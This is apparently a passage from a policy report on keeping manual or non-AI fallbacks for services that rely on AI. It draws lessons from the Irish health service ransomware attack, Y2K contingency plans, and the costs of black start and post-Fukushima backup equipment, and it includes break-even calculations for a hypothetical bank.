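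The evidence that experienced staff helped comes mainly from what people said afterwards. BBC News reported in 2019 that retired workers had returned to some of Hydro's plants to help run them by hand. In one study reviewed by Straw and colleagues, junior doctors who had trained entirely on digital systems struggled with paper. On social media, younger nurses wrote that older colleagues found the change easier. These accounts are consistent with the Romanian doctors' explanation, but nobody measured whether wards with older staff made fewer mistakes.

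There is even less evidence about recent practice. None of these studies compared operators that had rehearsed with similar ones that had not. According to PwC, Irish managers benefited from having managed a crisis during the COVID-19 pandemic, but that had not taught them how to reach 130,000 staff without email. Typical drills are also far shorter than real outages. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospitals spend an average of more than 24 days on their fallbacks after an attack, whereas the main Y2K rehearsals lasted four hours.

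Staff filled many of the gaps through extra effort. PwC thought the harm in Ireland would have been much worse without it. But Straw and colleagues found hospital workers elsewhere who described burnout and wanted to resign. If people leave after one long outage, the operator will have fewer trained staff for the next.

### Returning to the normal system

A month after the attack, about half of the HSE's applications were working. By 21 September, 130 days after the shutdown, it had recovered 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. Even that pace depended on luck, because on 20 May the attackers released a tool for unlocking the files without receiving a ransom. Without the tool, the HSE would have had to restore many systems from disks and tapes, which it said would have taken much longer.

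The HSE also had to decide when each hospital's systems were safe to use. Outside specialists first checked hospitals where the attackers had been active. The Comptroller and Auditor General describes three stages, called gateways: hospitals ran their internal systems without the internet, then allowed some specific connections, and finally returned to normal use. An operator could bring back an AI system in similar stages, first having it give advice that staff check, then letting it handle low-risk cases, and only later restoring full control. After an AI failure, engineers would need to compare the AI's decisions with those that people made while it was off, in addition to looking for traces of an intruder as they do after an attack.

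Staff had to enter weeks of paper notes into the computers. Many patients had received temporary record numbers, which staff later had to match to their existing files. Some information could not be recovered, and the HSE expected the gaps to affect care for some time. It could not say how many hours people had spent keeping the paper records or typing them up.

Planners can estimate this work in advance. Suppose the invented bank's reviewers write down their decisions on 3,000 payments a day during a two-week outage. Entering those 42,000 decisions at two minutes each would take 1,400 hours, or more than two working days for all 75 reviewers on duty. They could not reduce the backlog of unreviewed payments during that time, so the bank should hire temporary typists or give reviewers a simple offline program whose records it can import later.

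A backlog can remain after output returns to normal. American hospitals returned to their usual patient numbers within three weeks, but they would have needed to treat more patients than usual to catch up on postponed care, unless the patients whose care was postponed had gone elsewhere. In New Zealand, the number of people waiting four months for non-urgent surgery rose by 25 percent after a ransomware attack, according to a study cited by Straw and colleagues.

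### What these cases cannot show about AI

Most of the people in these cases had done the work by hand before, or worked with someone who had. The Irish health service still kept some records on paper, and Romania's hospitals had only recently stopped. A control room that has used AI for 15 years may have nobody with that experience. Its staff would probably be more like the junior doctors who struggled with paper than the retired workers who went back to Hydro.

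The staff also lost different tools than they would in an AI outage. Their computers mainly stored information and carried messages, while doctors kept up their diagnostic skills by using them every day. If AI had been making most of the diagnoses, doctors would have needed to recover a much harder skill than filling in a chart. Losing only the AI would be easier in another respect, because staff would still have their records, phones and email. The rise in deaths at attacked hospitals is therefore not a forecast of what would happen if a hospital lost its AI.

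Attacked hospitals could also send patients to neighbouring hospitals whose computers still worked. That would help less in an AI outage if the neighbours had lost the same supplier.

In all these cases, staff quickly knew they had to revert, because the lights went out, the files would not open or the check-in screens stopped working. An AI system that kept giving plausible but wrong answers would provide no such signal, so these cases offer almost no evidence on whether staff would revert from such a system in time.

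## Whether Y2K preparation worked, how long it lasted and how far it applies to AI

Everyone knew the date of the Y2K rollover in advance, whereas ransomware victims get no time to prepare. Most organisations that had to use a fallback at the rollover did so without the public noticing. People still disagree about whether the preparations worked or the danger had been small all along.

### Faults that staff worked around

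At the end of January 2000, GAO told Congress about faults that American agencies and other governments had reported since the rollover. In these cases staff used a fallback:

| Service | What went wrong | Fallback | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence satellite | A ground station could not process its data | Backup procedures | Until 3 January |
| Nuclear material accounting at Oak Ridge | A file transfer failed | Magnetic tape | A short time |
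| Medicare payments | A bank could not receive transfers electronically | Diskettes sent by overnight mail | 3 to 6 January |
| Unemployment claims in Florida and Kentucky | A telephone system rejected people with earnings in 1999 | Paper forms that claimants already had | Until 4 January in Florida and 7 January in Kentucky |
| Six welfare and health programmes in Guam | Replacement systems were not ready | Manual processing | No end date given |
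| Navajo Nation police dispatch | Seven of eight servers failed | Manual dispatch | Up to 19 January |
| Power station in Kazakhstan | The owner had no money to replace old systems | Manual control | Still in use on 6 January |

The satellite station is the clearest example of a minimum acceptable level in use. The Defense Department did less than it normally would in peacetime but, according to its deputy secretary, still met its high-priority needs. Medicare's diskettes also worked. At least $50 million reached hospitals and nursing homes a day late, but within the 30 days Medicare had to pay. Oak Ridge was easier because the system normally stood idle at weekends and staff found the fault during a test.

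Manual work suited some services better than others. Grenada's customs service, which was waiting for new software, called its manual backup "just as efficient". The Kazakh power station reported difficulties because each of its generating units had 250 devices to control.

One Medicare contractor received about 11,000 claims with impossible dates and changed the dates itself. Federal officials told it to stop because the hospitals and doctors who sent the claims had not agreed to the changes. Operators should decide in advance which records staff may alter during a failure.

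Other services had no fallback, including the FAA's system for detecting wind shear, a sudden change in wind that can endanger aircraft. The system failed at eight American sites for between five minutes and just over two hours. GAO noted that the failure could have affected flights if the weather had been severe.

The reports probably leave out many faults. The government could not make private companies disclose theirs, and John Koskinen of the President's Council said some companies were probably having problems without reporting them.

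### The sceptics' case

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 1999 that the danger was exaggerated. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he concluded that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K compliance was wasted. The cheaper alternative was "fix on failure", waiting to see what broke and then repairing it. Quiggin would still have repaired in advance the few critical systems that had to run continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation system.

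The main evidence came from countries and organizations that had done little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body met for the first time in February 1999, and Italians worked only on critical systems. Much of eastern Europe almost ignored the problem. Schools and small firms that had made no repairs opened in January with few difficulties. Quiggin argued that, on the usual account of the bug, countries that still relied on old mainframes and programs should have had the worst trouble.

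Quiggin also thought that serious faults would have appeared earlier. Programmers who stored two-digit years to save space were unlikely to have added careful leap-year rules, so leap years must have caused errors since the 1960s. Staff had presumably corrected these errors or temporarily gone back to manual work, and nobody had thought it worth reporting.

Many organisations had also begun their 2000 financial year during 1999. The consultancy Gartner estimated that 35 percent of Y2K failures would happen in 1999, which left about twice as many for 2000. Nobody had reported a critical system failure in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero.

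That estimate is too confident, because a quiet 1999 was good evidence against hundreds of critical failures but not against a few. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been one, there would still have been a 37 percent chance (e^−1) of seeing none, and Gartner's proportions would imply nearly two (65 ÷ 35) in 2000.

Quiggin's explanation for the spending is more persuasive. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for being right but might face a lawsuit for being wrong. A manager who spent too much could say that the spending had prevented a disaster. This may be why English-speaking countries, which rely more on lawsuits to assign blame, did so much more than other countries.

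### Replies to the sceptics

One reply is that the countries that did little depended less on computers. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under the United Nations to help coordinate national programmes, compared spending in 50 countries after adjusting for the number of automated systems in each. Adjusted spending ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. The center said that countries more dependent on computers had spent proportionately more, but the adjustment already accounted for the number of systems, so that cannot explain the 159-fold difference. Quiggin called the reply absurd for a country like Italy, where computers were everywhere.

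The center's better argument was that late starters could use other people's work. In 1996, repairs to large business programs cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. Instead it fell to a few cents as automated tools improved. Early testers also found that serious faults in embedded devices occurred in only a few situations, so late starters did not have to check everything again.

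Down To Earth, an Indian magazine, also lists South Korea and Russia among the countries that did little to prepare, but argues that the sceptics overlook software patches. A small firm that installed its supplier's latest update might have fixed a date fault without knowing it.

Quiggin replied that if copying was so cheap, Australia should have waited and copied too. This is fair for some of the spending, but someone had to build the tools and run the first tests. The center said the early starters were those who depended most on technology and could not wait.

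Some countries also prepared more than outsiders realised. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem thought it might have underestimated how much repair work took place in the last two months of 1999 and how much multinational companies had pushed their host countries to prepare. Many of the late repairs only set computer clocks back, which postponed the problem.

Other countries may have hidden their Y2K faults. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* quotes the panel's chairman, Robert Bennett, telling the Senate that many people overseas were too embarrassed to talk about them. A country could keep a payroll error quiet, but it would struggle to hide a national blackout.

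A fault in credit card software gives each side some support. More than 7,000 small merchants had not upgraded a payment program, although its supplier said it had warned them in February 1999. After the rollover the program produced over 470,000 duplicate transactions, so unrepaired software did fail. But the card companies stopped settling payments for merchants who had not upgraded, and had corrected the vast majority of the duplicates by 26 January. Fix on failure worked much as Quiggin described, although some customers paid twice in the meantime.

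Forecasts of embedded chip failures were far too high. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001 percent. On a circuit board with 50 chips, a 2 percent failure rate gives a 64 percent chance that at least one chip will fail. At 0.001 percent, the chance is about 1 in 2,000. The Senate committee still considered the effort justified, because the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999 had suggested a serious threat.

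The repairs to large and important systems were probably worth making. Britain's Ministry of Defence identified more than 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical to its work, and reported that 35 percent needed fixing. Some of the checks on ordinary equipment are much harder to defend. In *Y2K*, a look back after 25 years, Quiggin recalls that a government body was advised to check whether its microwave ovens were compliant. Quiggin adds that almost nobody has changed their mind since, and that there was almost no serious research into the costs and benefits.

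### Repairs and fallbacks are separate questions

A service may have kept running on 1 January 2000 because it had been repaired well, never had a serious fault, or had a good fallback. Nearly all the argument since then has been about the first two explanations. With so few failures, most organisations had no reason to use their contingency plans, so the quiet rollover is little evidence of whether those plans would have worked.

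The organisations that used a fallback had unusually good conditions. Every federal emergency centre was open, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had about 800 people on duty. The rollover fell on a holiday weekend, which gave staff two days to find faults before most offices opened. The fallbacks GAO described usually replaced one system for a few days or weeks. They are reasonable evidence that a prepared team can handle a failure of that size, but not a longer or wider one.

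Countries that had made few repairs may have tested their fallbacks more thoroughly. According to the Senate committee, many had started so late that contingency planning was their only option. In many cases their infrastructure companies switched to manual operation for the rollover, put extra staff on standby, or both. This worked better than the committee had expected. The committee's account of the results abroad has no figures for how much these companies produced manually or for how long.

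The sceptics' argument is therefore weaker against fallbacks than against repairs. An organisation that plans to fix a system after it fails needs a way to work until it is fixed. Guam had not replaced its systems in time, and could keep its welfare programmes going only because staff could process them by hand. Quiggin did not oppose this kind of preparation. He thought a more sceptical government might have spent less overall and put a larger share of the money into general disaster preparedness.

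### What lasted after 2000

The attacks of 11 September 2001 tested some of the financial industry's plans 20 months after the rollover. Nasdaq's offices a few hundred feet from the World Trade Center escaped serious damage but lost power and normal communications, and about 200 employees moved to sites in Connecticut and New Jersey. Gregor Bailar, the chief information officer of Nasdaq's parent company, told Computerworld that Y2K planning had let the company rehearse for a disaster. His pager broke during the evacuation, but senior managers could still reach each other through a crisis telephone line.

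John McCarthy, a former deputy director of the federal Y2K coordination centre, said the financial industry would have been less prepared without Y2K. McCarthy had helped run the Y2K effort and by then sold advice on managing risk, so this was not a neutral opinion. But Annette Zimmerman, an executive at a Utah credit union, made a similar point, telling CU Times in 2002 that Y2K had made contingency planning a top priority for many financial institutions. Zimmerman added that a plan stays useful only if it is regularly reviewed, updated and tested.

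The attacks also exposed gaps. Cynthia Bonnette, an official at the federal agency that insures bank deposits, said planners needed to think more about panic and about who would take over if key people could not be reached. A software supplier to credit unions said its customers now had to consider what they would do if no aircraft could carry their data or staff to a backup site. Y2K plans had helped with moving people and keeping in touch, but they had been written mostly with computers in mind.

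Government agencies also said that their plans had lasting value. The State Department reported that its plans would cover a failure of the systems concerned, whatever the cause. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it was better prepared for several emergencies at once. GAO included these accounts in its September 2000 review of the lessons from Y2K but did not verify them.

In the same review, however, only eight months after the rollover, GAO reported that its recent audits of 24 of the largest federal agencies had found significant weaknesses in computer security, including weak or missing plans for keeping services going. Y2K plans may have covered the date fault but not an intruder or a fire, or agencies may already have let the plans lapse; GAO did not say which.

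By the end of February 2000, the groups that had pressed agencies to prepare were disbanding. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center was due to close the next day. The federal coordination centre, which had about 175 to 200 people, mostly on loan from other agencies, ended full operations on 7 January and reopened for the leap day. FEMA was considering whether to reuse the centre's system for reporting failures, but the loaned staff had their old jobs to return to.

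GAO concluded that agencies had kept many of their Y2K plans and inventories, but nobody had sustained the focused leadership across government. It wanted Congress to create a chief information officer for the whole federal government. OMB opposed this, saying one of its deputy directors already had the necessary authority.

A later GAO review suggests that agencies' continuity planning had slipped after Y2K. In 1999 OMB listed 43 "high-impact" programmes, such as Medicare and food stamps, that agencies had to protect from Y2K failures. In February 2004 GAO reported on 34 continuity plans that agencies had in place in October 2002. These agencies ran 38 of the high-impact programmes but had left 20 of them off their lists of essential functions. More than three-quarters of the plans did not fully identify what an agency needed from other organisations, although dependence on others had been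 a main concern of Y2K. A follow-up in 2005 found that the plans had improved.

The UK Government reported in April 2000 that every department had an up-to-date continuity plan. Two of them, the Home Office and the Department of Social Security, had staff who worked only on continuity planning. But the Government warned that departments would lose the benefit unless they built on the work, and that its map of the national infrastructure would go out of date unless someone maintained it. On the day the Government's report came out, Margaret Beckett told Parliament that the mapping "will be of lasting benefit" (Hansard, 2000).

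### How far the comparison with AI holds

As early as 2000, OMB said that Y2K was simpler than other problems because it was finite and had a fixed deadline, and that the same approach might not be the most effective one elsewhere. GAO replied that other problems would still need sustained leadership. The two views are compatible, and the rapid loss of leadership after the rollover supports both, since leadership mattered and was much easier to maintain while there was a deadline.

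Australia's Treasury also advised that, unlike most economic disturbances, Y2K had a precisely known date, so firms could arrange alternatives in advance (quoted in the Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*). An AI system, by contrast, can fail at any hour. If the people who can run its fallback work a 40-hour week, a failure at a random time has only a 24 percent chance (40 ÷ 168) of starting while they are on duty.

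Y2K faults were also easier to recognise. Some programs kept running and passed wrong results to other systems, as the International Y2K Cooperation Center had feared, but the errors often involved impossible dates. Ten minutes after the rollover, a contractor's weather system for American flight service stations began dating its data 2010. It then rejected data from the National Weather Service, and 13 stations stopped receiving proper updates. The contractor reloaded the software, and service returned to normal in about two hours.

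An AI system could instead forecast a wind of 15 knots when the real wind will be 30. A simple check would not reject that forecast, because 15 knots is a possible wind speed. Engineers could also reproduce a date fault by setting a test computer's clock forward, whereas an AI system may make a serious mistake only in conditions that nobody has thought to test.

Engineers had to make most Y2K repairs only once. One exception was a common method that kept two-digit years and used a pivot year to decide which century they belonged to. With a pivot of 30, for example, a program reads 29 as 2029 but 30 as 1930. The Senate committee warned that such programs could fail again as their pivot years approached, though the engineers knew when that would be. The fallback for an AI system needs constant upkeep, which makes it more like computer security, a problem OMB considered harder than Y2K.

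Many staff on duty at the Y2K rollover had done the work by hand before, although Social Security had already found that some of its employees could no longer take a claim on paper. The tasks staff took over were mostly simple, such as filling in forms, recording calls and carrying data from one computer to another. An operator that loses its AI, however, may need people to forecast demand or diagnose a fault, and may have nobody who has ever done that without AI. The Y2K fallbacks probably make returning to manual work look easier than it would be for such an operator.

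Organisations that start late on a fallback for AI also cannot expect the help that late starters had with Y2K. During Y2K, one company could repair a fault for thousands of customers, who only had to install the fix. A water company could copy another's plan for running without AI, but no other company could supply staff who know its valves and pipes. The experience of Italy and of small firms, the sceptics' best evidence, is therefore a poor reason to put off preparing a fallback for AI.

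Fix on failure still makes sense for AI systems that a service can do without for a while. It is less attractive than it was for Y2K because customers usually cannot repair a supplier's model and have to wait for the supplier to do it. A water company could wait weeks for repairs to an AI system that drafts its customer newsletters. If AI also controlled how much chlorine went into the water, the company would need a tested fallback before the AI failed.

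## What it costs to keep a fallback working

A water company that maintains a fallback for its chlorine controls pays for it every year and may never use it. The Y2K record is less useful for estimating this cost than for planning or rehearsal, because most organisations counted repairs and contingency work together. Better cost figures come from services that already pay for standing fallbacks, such as power stations that can restart the grid after a blackout.

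### What the Y2K totals include

On 1 January 2000 John Koskinen, chair of the President's Council, estimated that the world had spent $200 billion on Y2K. The United States accounted for half of that, including more than $8.5 billion spent by the federal government, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999).

The Commerce Department had published the same $100 billion estimate of American costs in November 1999, equal to $365 per person. Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999) explains that the estimate covered 1995 to 2001 and allowed for unexpected breakdowns after the rollover. If Koskinen was using that estimate, his total was partly a forecast of future spending.

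Earlier forecasts were much less accurate. In 1996 some consultants expected the United States to spend as much as $300 billion, and the federal government $30 billion, according to Nextgov (1999). Federal agencies' own early estimates were too low. They totaled $2.3 billion when OMB first added them up in February 1997, and $8.7 billion by May 1999.

Companies' Y2K spending is also hard to divide between contingency planning and other work. Bell Atlantic, a telephone company, spent close to $400 million on Y2K. Bank Director's *Contingency Planning* (2011) reports that banks and other financial firms spent an estimated $50 billion. It says they put significant resources into contingency planning but gives no amount.

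Many organisations could not have separated the two. When GAO asked 24 large federal agencies what they had spent on Y2K from 1996 to 1998, only seven gave actual costs for the whole period. Nine had not tracked Y2K costs separately, and the Interior Department said nobody had required it to.

### The few figures for contingency work alone

The best evidence comes from the $3.35 billion emergency fund that Congress created in October 1998, with $2.25 billion for civilian agencies and $1.1 billion for the Defense Department. The money was available until September 2001. Agencies had to justify their requests, so there is a record of what they planned to buy.

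By May 1999 OMB had released $935 million to the Defense Department, which planned to spend about $262 million of it on contingency planning and the rest on tests and operational evaluations. Civilian agencies had received $1.72 billion and appear to have set aside about $77 million for contingency planning, compared with $720 million for repairing, testing and installing systems.

Agencies planned to spend about 13 percent of the money released on contingency planning, with 28 percent at the Defense Department and 4 percent elsewhere. They may also have paid for other contingency work from their ordinary budgets. Even so, these shares suggest that the $100 billion is a poor measure of what it cost to prepare fallbacks.

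Using a fallback can cost far more than planning one. In August 1998 the agency that ran Medicare estimated it would need $311 million to deal with Y2K emergencies, or $537 million if things went badly. The money would pay for tasks such as handling extra paper claims and correcting wrong payments. The agency's parent department included the lower figure in its Y2K estimate, but the Office of Management and Budget left it out of the government-wide total.

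The Department of Labor asked for $274,000 to design a prototype fallback system, running on personal computers, for any state that could not use its own unemployment insurance system. The request did not cover the staff who would have to enter the claims.

Late planning made the costs harder to predict. At the U.S. Senate's *Joint Hearing on Federal Agency Y2K Spending* (1999), Senator Robert Bennett complained that many agencies had missed the June deadline for submitting contingency plans, so Congress could not estimate the cost of carrying them out. In October GAO reported that the FBI had not compared the costs and benefits of its options. An operator preparing to run without AI could avoid both problems by giving the fallback its own budget from the start.

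Agencies put off other work to prepare for Y2K, and these delays never appeared in any budget. Medicare's managers delayed all or part of seven changes required by a 1997 law. Congress postponed 13 tax provisions because the IRS was worried about finishing its repairs. An operator that assigns its best engineers to a fallback will also have to delay other work.

### What standing fallbacks cost today

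Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start. After a total blackout, operators rely on a few "black start" units that can start without it and then supply the power to start the others. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states and Washington, DC, arranges for some owners to keep such units ready.

The service cost $51 million in 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). That was 0.1 percent of the total cost of wholesale power, or 6 cents per megawatt-hour. A household using 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay about 60 cents if its supplier passed on the whole charge.

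PJM (2025) sets out the basic formula for the payments:

yearly payment = (fixed costs + variable costs + training + fuel storage) × (1 + incentive)

The incentive gives owners a reason to offer the service beyond recovering their costs. Under a rule described in PJM's *Review of Black Start Formula and Cost Components*, a unit that has not passed a test in the previous 13 months loses its monthly payment until it passes one. This rule would be worth copying for non-AI fallbacks.

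Black start is cheap per customer because a few generating units can restart a grid that serves millions of people. Many non-AI fallbacks will not have that advantage, because each operator needs its own trained staff.

American nuclear operators paid much more. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded all but one of the emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The US nuclear regulator then required operators to prepare for losing their plants' permanent safety equipment. They bought portable pumps, generators and batteries, stored them at each site and fitted standard connection points so staff could attach the equipment quickly.

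Prices for this equipment vary enormously because they cover different things:

- NEI's *Upgrades to Backup Safety Systems Part of Fukushima Response*, from the industry's trade body, puts the cost of all post-Fukushima work at more than $4 billion. With about 100 reactors in the country at the time, that is roughly $40 million each. It includes new vents, new instruments and fresh studies of earthquakes and floods.
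- Power Magazine reported an early suggestion that the portable equipment could cost up to $2 million per reactor.
- NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) estimates the cost of the final rule at about $110,000 per site. The regulator counted only what the rule added to its earlier orders, which plants had already carried out or were carrying out.

The last figure greatly understates the cost of the fallback. A government that makes non-AI fallbacks compulsory should publish the whole cost, including work that operators have already done under earlier rules or voluntary guidance.

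The nuclear industry saved some money by sharing backup equipment. According to *National SAFER Response Centers*, every American nuclear operator has a contract for extra equipment held off site, which centres in Phoenix and Memphis can deliver to any plant within 24 hours. This works because two distant plants are unlikely to need the equipment on the same day. A shared backup would work less well for customers of a single AI supplier, because they could all lose service at once, but they could still share the cost of designing drills.

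The Nordic countries, where people rarely use cash, have begun to treat it partly as a fallback for electronic payments. Sweden has required its largest banks to provide cash services since 2021, and Norway strengthened customers' right to pay cash in shops in October 2024. Sweden's central bank set July 2026 as the target for letting people buy essentials by card while shops are offline. Banks, card companies and shops bear most of the cost of these measures and presumably pass it on to customers through fees and prices, which makes it much harder to see than PJM's 6 cents.

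### A yearly budget for the invented bank

The invented bank needs 105 trained reviewers to cover its minimum acceptable level every day of the week. Suppose each practises for four days a year, at a cost of $500 a day:

| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Practice and drills | 105 people × 4 days × $500 | $210,000 |
| Equipment | Offline software, computers, up-to-date documents and an outside audit | $290,000 |
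| Efficiency given up | Slower upgrades and simpler ways of working | $500,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,000,000** |

The half-million dollars of lost efficiency is the easiest item to overlook, because the bank never receives a bill for it. The bank might, for example, delay an upgrade until engineers have adapted the fallback, or keep its records in a form that both people and the AI can read. Managers could estimate the loss by asking how they would run the service if they knew the AI would never fail.

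The budget assumes that the reviewers have other useful jobs at the bank and can leave those jobs in an emergency. If the bank employed 105 people only to wait for a failure, and each worked 230 days a year, their pay would come to about $12 million a year. A bank can therefore afford spare staff mainly when they do other work in normal times. If a bank has cut its workforce to the minimum, its other departments may be unable to release anyone.

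The budget also leaves out the daily check of the AI's decisions, because the bank should be doing this anyway. Including it would add $912,500 a year for five reviewers a day and almost double the total. The four extra days are enough only because the daily check keeps people in practice.

### When a fallback pays for itself

Let p be the chance that the bank will need its fallback in a given year, and L the loss from an outage if it has none. The expected loss without a fallback is p × L a year. Now let S be the part of the loss that the fallback avoids when it works, r the chance that it works, and C its yearly cost. With the fallback, the bank can expect to lose or spend:

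p × (L − r × S) + C

The bank breaks even when this equals p × L. Cancelling p × L from both sides leaves:

p × r × S = C

With S at $40 million and C at $1 million, a fallback that works half the time breaks even when p is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 40), or 5 percent, which means it is needed about once every 20 years. If it works 80 percent of the time, it breaks even when p is about 3 percent, or once every 32 years.

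This table shows the break-even chance for other values, with the yearly cost still at $1 million:

| Loss avoided (S) | Works 20% of the time | Works 50% of the time | Works 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 20% | 12.5% |
| $40 million | 12.5% | 5% | 3.1% |
| $200 million | 2.5% | 1% | 0.6% |

An unrehearsed fallback may well belong in the first column, where it is a poor investment for the bank unless outages are frequent. The bank can also use the rule to decide how much to spend on improving the fallback. If it expects to need the fallback once every 20 years, raising r from 0.5 to 0.8 is worth 0.05 × 0.3 × $40 million, or $600,000 a year, so better drills that achieve this would be worthwhile if they cost less than that.

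The annual chance of needing the fallback, p, is the hardest number to estimate, because few operators have relied on AI for long. Ten years without a serious failure would be weak evidence that the AI was safe. Even if p were 10 percent, twice the break-even level for the less reliable fallback, the bank would still have a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) of seeing no serious failure in that time.

The estimate should also include every other event that would make the fallback useful. Two small credit unions that lost their computers in the attacks of 11 September 2001 had their systems running again at backup sites within about two days, according to Bank Director. A bank that had counted only date faults would have undervalued its Y2K contingency work.

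The loss avoided varies between processes within the same company. A banking consultant quoted in the article thought a bank could stop making loans for 72 hours without much trouble, but would have problems if it stopped processing cheques for that long. A bank should therefore calculate S separately for each process, and may find that some AI systems do not need a fallback.

The rule treats a small chance of a very large loss as no worse than a certain loss of the average amount. A bank that would go bankrupt from a $40 million loss could reasonably pay more than the rule suggests. A hospital would also have to decide how to count deaths in the calculation, and might prefer to set a minimum acceptable level of care and find the cheapest way to meet it.

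### Why private operators spend too little

An operator pays the full cost of its fallback, while customers suffer much of the loss when a service fails. Suppose the invented bank would bear only $10 million of the $40 million loss, and the rest would fall on people who could not pay their rent and shops that could not sell. With p at 5 percent and r at 0.8, the fallback would save the bank $400,000 a year but cost it $1 million. A sensible board would refuse to pay for it, even though it would save $1.6 million a year when everyone's losses are counted.

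Competition adds to the pressure to cut fallbacks. Customers can compare two banks' fees, but not how well their reviewers would cope without AI, so a bank that drops its fallback can charge less and appear just as reliable. The manager who closes the fallback can show the saving in the next accounts, and will probably have changed jobs before anyone needs it.

According to Quiggin, fear of lawsuits drove much Y2K spending. That fear may be weaker with AI, because if a supplier's outage hits a whole industry, each company can point out that its competitors failed too.

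Some operators may expect the government to pay. Before the rollover, GAO noted that the federal government reimbursed states for part of the cost of running programmes such as Medicaid, and that the amount it reimbursed would probably rise if states had to use their contingency plans. Sharing costs this way helps people who depend on the service, but a state that pays only part of the cost of a failure has less reason to prevent it.

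### Who should pay

Governments have four main ways to close the gap, and each suits a different kind of operator.

| Method | Who pays first | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated tariff | Customers, through a charge | Steady money that can depend on passing a test | The regulator may set the price too high |
| Mandate | The operator | Competitors face the same cost | Some operators will do the minimum |
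| Grant | Taxpayers | Fast, and useful for small operators | Money can run out or go to other things |
| Insurance | The operator, through premiums | The price can reflect the risk | It pays for losses but does not restore the service |

A regulated tariff is probably the best choice for power and water companies, because their customers usually cannot switch and a regulator often already approves their prices. But the tariff needs supervision. PJM's market monitor has argued for years that owners of black start units are overpaid because PJM did not update part of its payment formula after a tax cut took effect in 2018. In September 2025 the federal energy regulator approved a settlement that, according to the monitor, allowed the overpayments to continue.

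Mandates work better where companies compete, because they stop any company from undercutting the others by dropping its fallback. They are most useful when they specify a result. From 31 December 2026, Britain's electricity system operator must be able to restore 60 percent of each region's demand within 24 hours of a national blackout, and all demand within five days, according to NESO's *Assurance Framework 2025–26* (2024). A similar rule could require banks to clear a fixed share of urgent payments without AI and let them decide how.

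Requiring a fallback doesn't provide the money to maintain it. Yadav, Hansen and colleagues (2018), in *Risk and Cost Analysis of Utilizing FLEX Equipment for O&M Cost Reduction*, cite an analysis in which 63 of 79 American nuclear plants lost money in 2016. They note that the plants' portable safety equipment sits unused most of the time, and suggest also using it during normal operation. For example, a portable pump could replace a broken one so that the plant doesn't have to shut down. Plants would need a clear procedure for returning the pump to emergency use. The invented bank similarly uses its fallback during normal operation by having its reviewers check the AI every day.

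Grants suit a single large purchase better than yearly upkeep. GAO later counted the special measures that gave agencies staff and money among the reasons for the federal government's success with Y2K. But about 38 percent of the civilian emergency fund went to a category consisting mainly of new personal computers and network equipment. In several cases, agencies used the fund to replace money cut from their regular budgets, and not all the work it paid for was related to Y2K. A small rural water company might still need a grant to install manual controls, because it has few customers to share the cost.

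Insurance could reward operators for testing. If p is 5 percent, insuring a $40 million loss costs at least $2 million a year on average. A fallback that works 80 percent of the time would cut the expected payout by $1.6 million, so an insurer could offer a discount larger than the fallback's $1 million cost. The insurer would need evidence from a recent drill to know that r was 0.8. It might also refuse to cover the failure of a major AI supplier, because thousands of customers could claim on the same day. Even if the insurer paid, the money would not restore water to households during an outage.

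### The case for spending the money on the AI

An operator with $1 million a year to spend on a fallback might do better to spend it on making its AI more reliable. It could pay for closer monitoring, more testing before each update, or a connection to a second supplier. These also improve everyday service, whereas a fallback is mostly useful when the AI fails.

Suppose the bank could use the money to reduce the chance of an outage from 5 percent a year to 2 percent. Preventing an outage avoids the whole loss, including the part a fallback would not have saved. If that loss is $50 million, the improvement is worth 0.03 × $50 million, or $1.5 million a year. That is clearly more than the $1 million a year that a poorly rehearsed fallback is worth if it works half the time, and about the same as the $1.6 million that a well-rehearsed one is worth if it works 80 percent of the time.

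A fallback may also protect against only a small share of an operator's risks. In the example Yadav and colleagues modelled, total losses of power accounted for 10 percent of a reactor's risk of core damage without the portable equipment and 3 percent with it. If the other risks stayed the same, the equipment removed nearly three-quarters of the risk from power loss but only about 7 percent of the total risk.

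The weak point in the argument for reliability is the assumption that engineers know what will fail. Fukushima had several emergency generators, but one tsunami flooded nearly all of them. Adding another in the same place would have made the plant look safer without helping much. Likewise, better testing of an AI model doesn't protect against a legal ban, a supplier's bankruptcy or an order to disconnect from outside networks. A fallback that does not depend on the AI can help in all of these cases, and in some that nobody has predicted.

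An operator can therefore spend first on preventing the failures its engineers understand, then recalculate what a fallback is worth. Once the bank has cut the chance of an outage to 2 percent, even a well-rehearsed fallback is worth only $640,000 a year, so the bank would have to find a cheaper one or persuade its regulator that customers' losses justify the rest of the cost. For a water company that could avoid $200 million of harm, the same fallback would be worth $3.2 million a year, and the company should pay for both prevention and the fallback.
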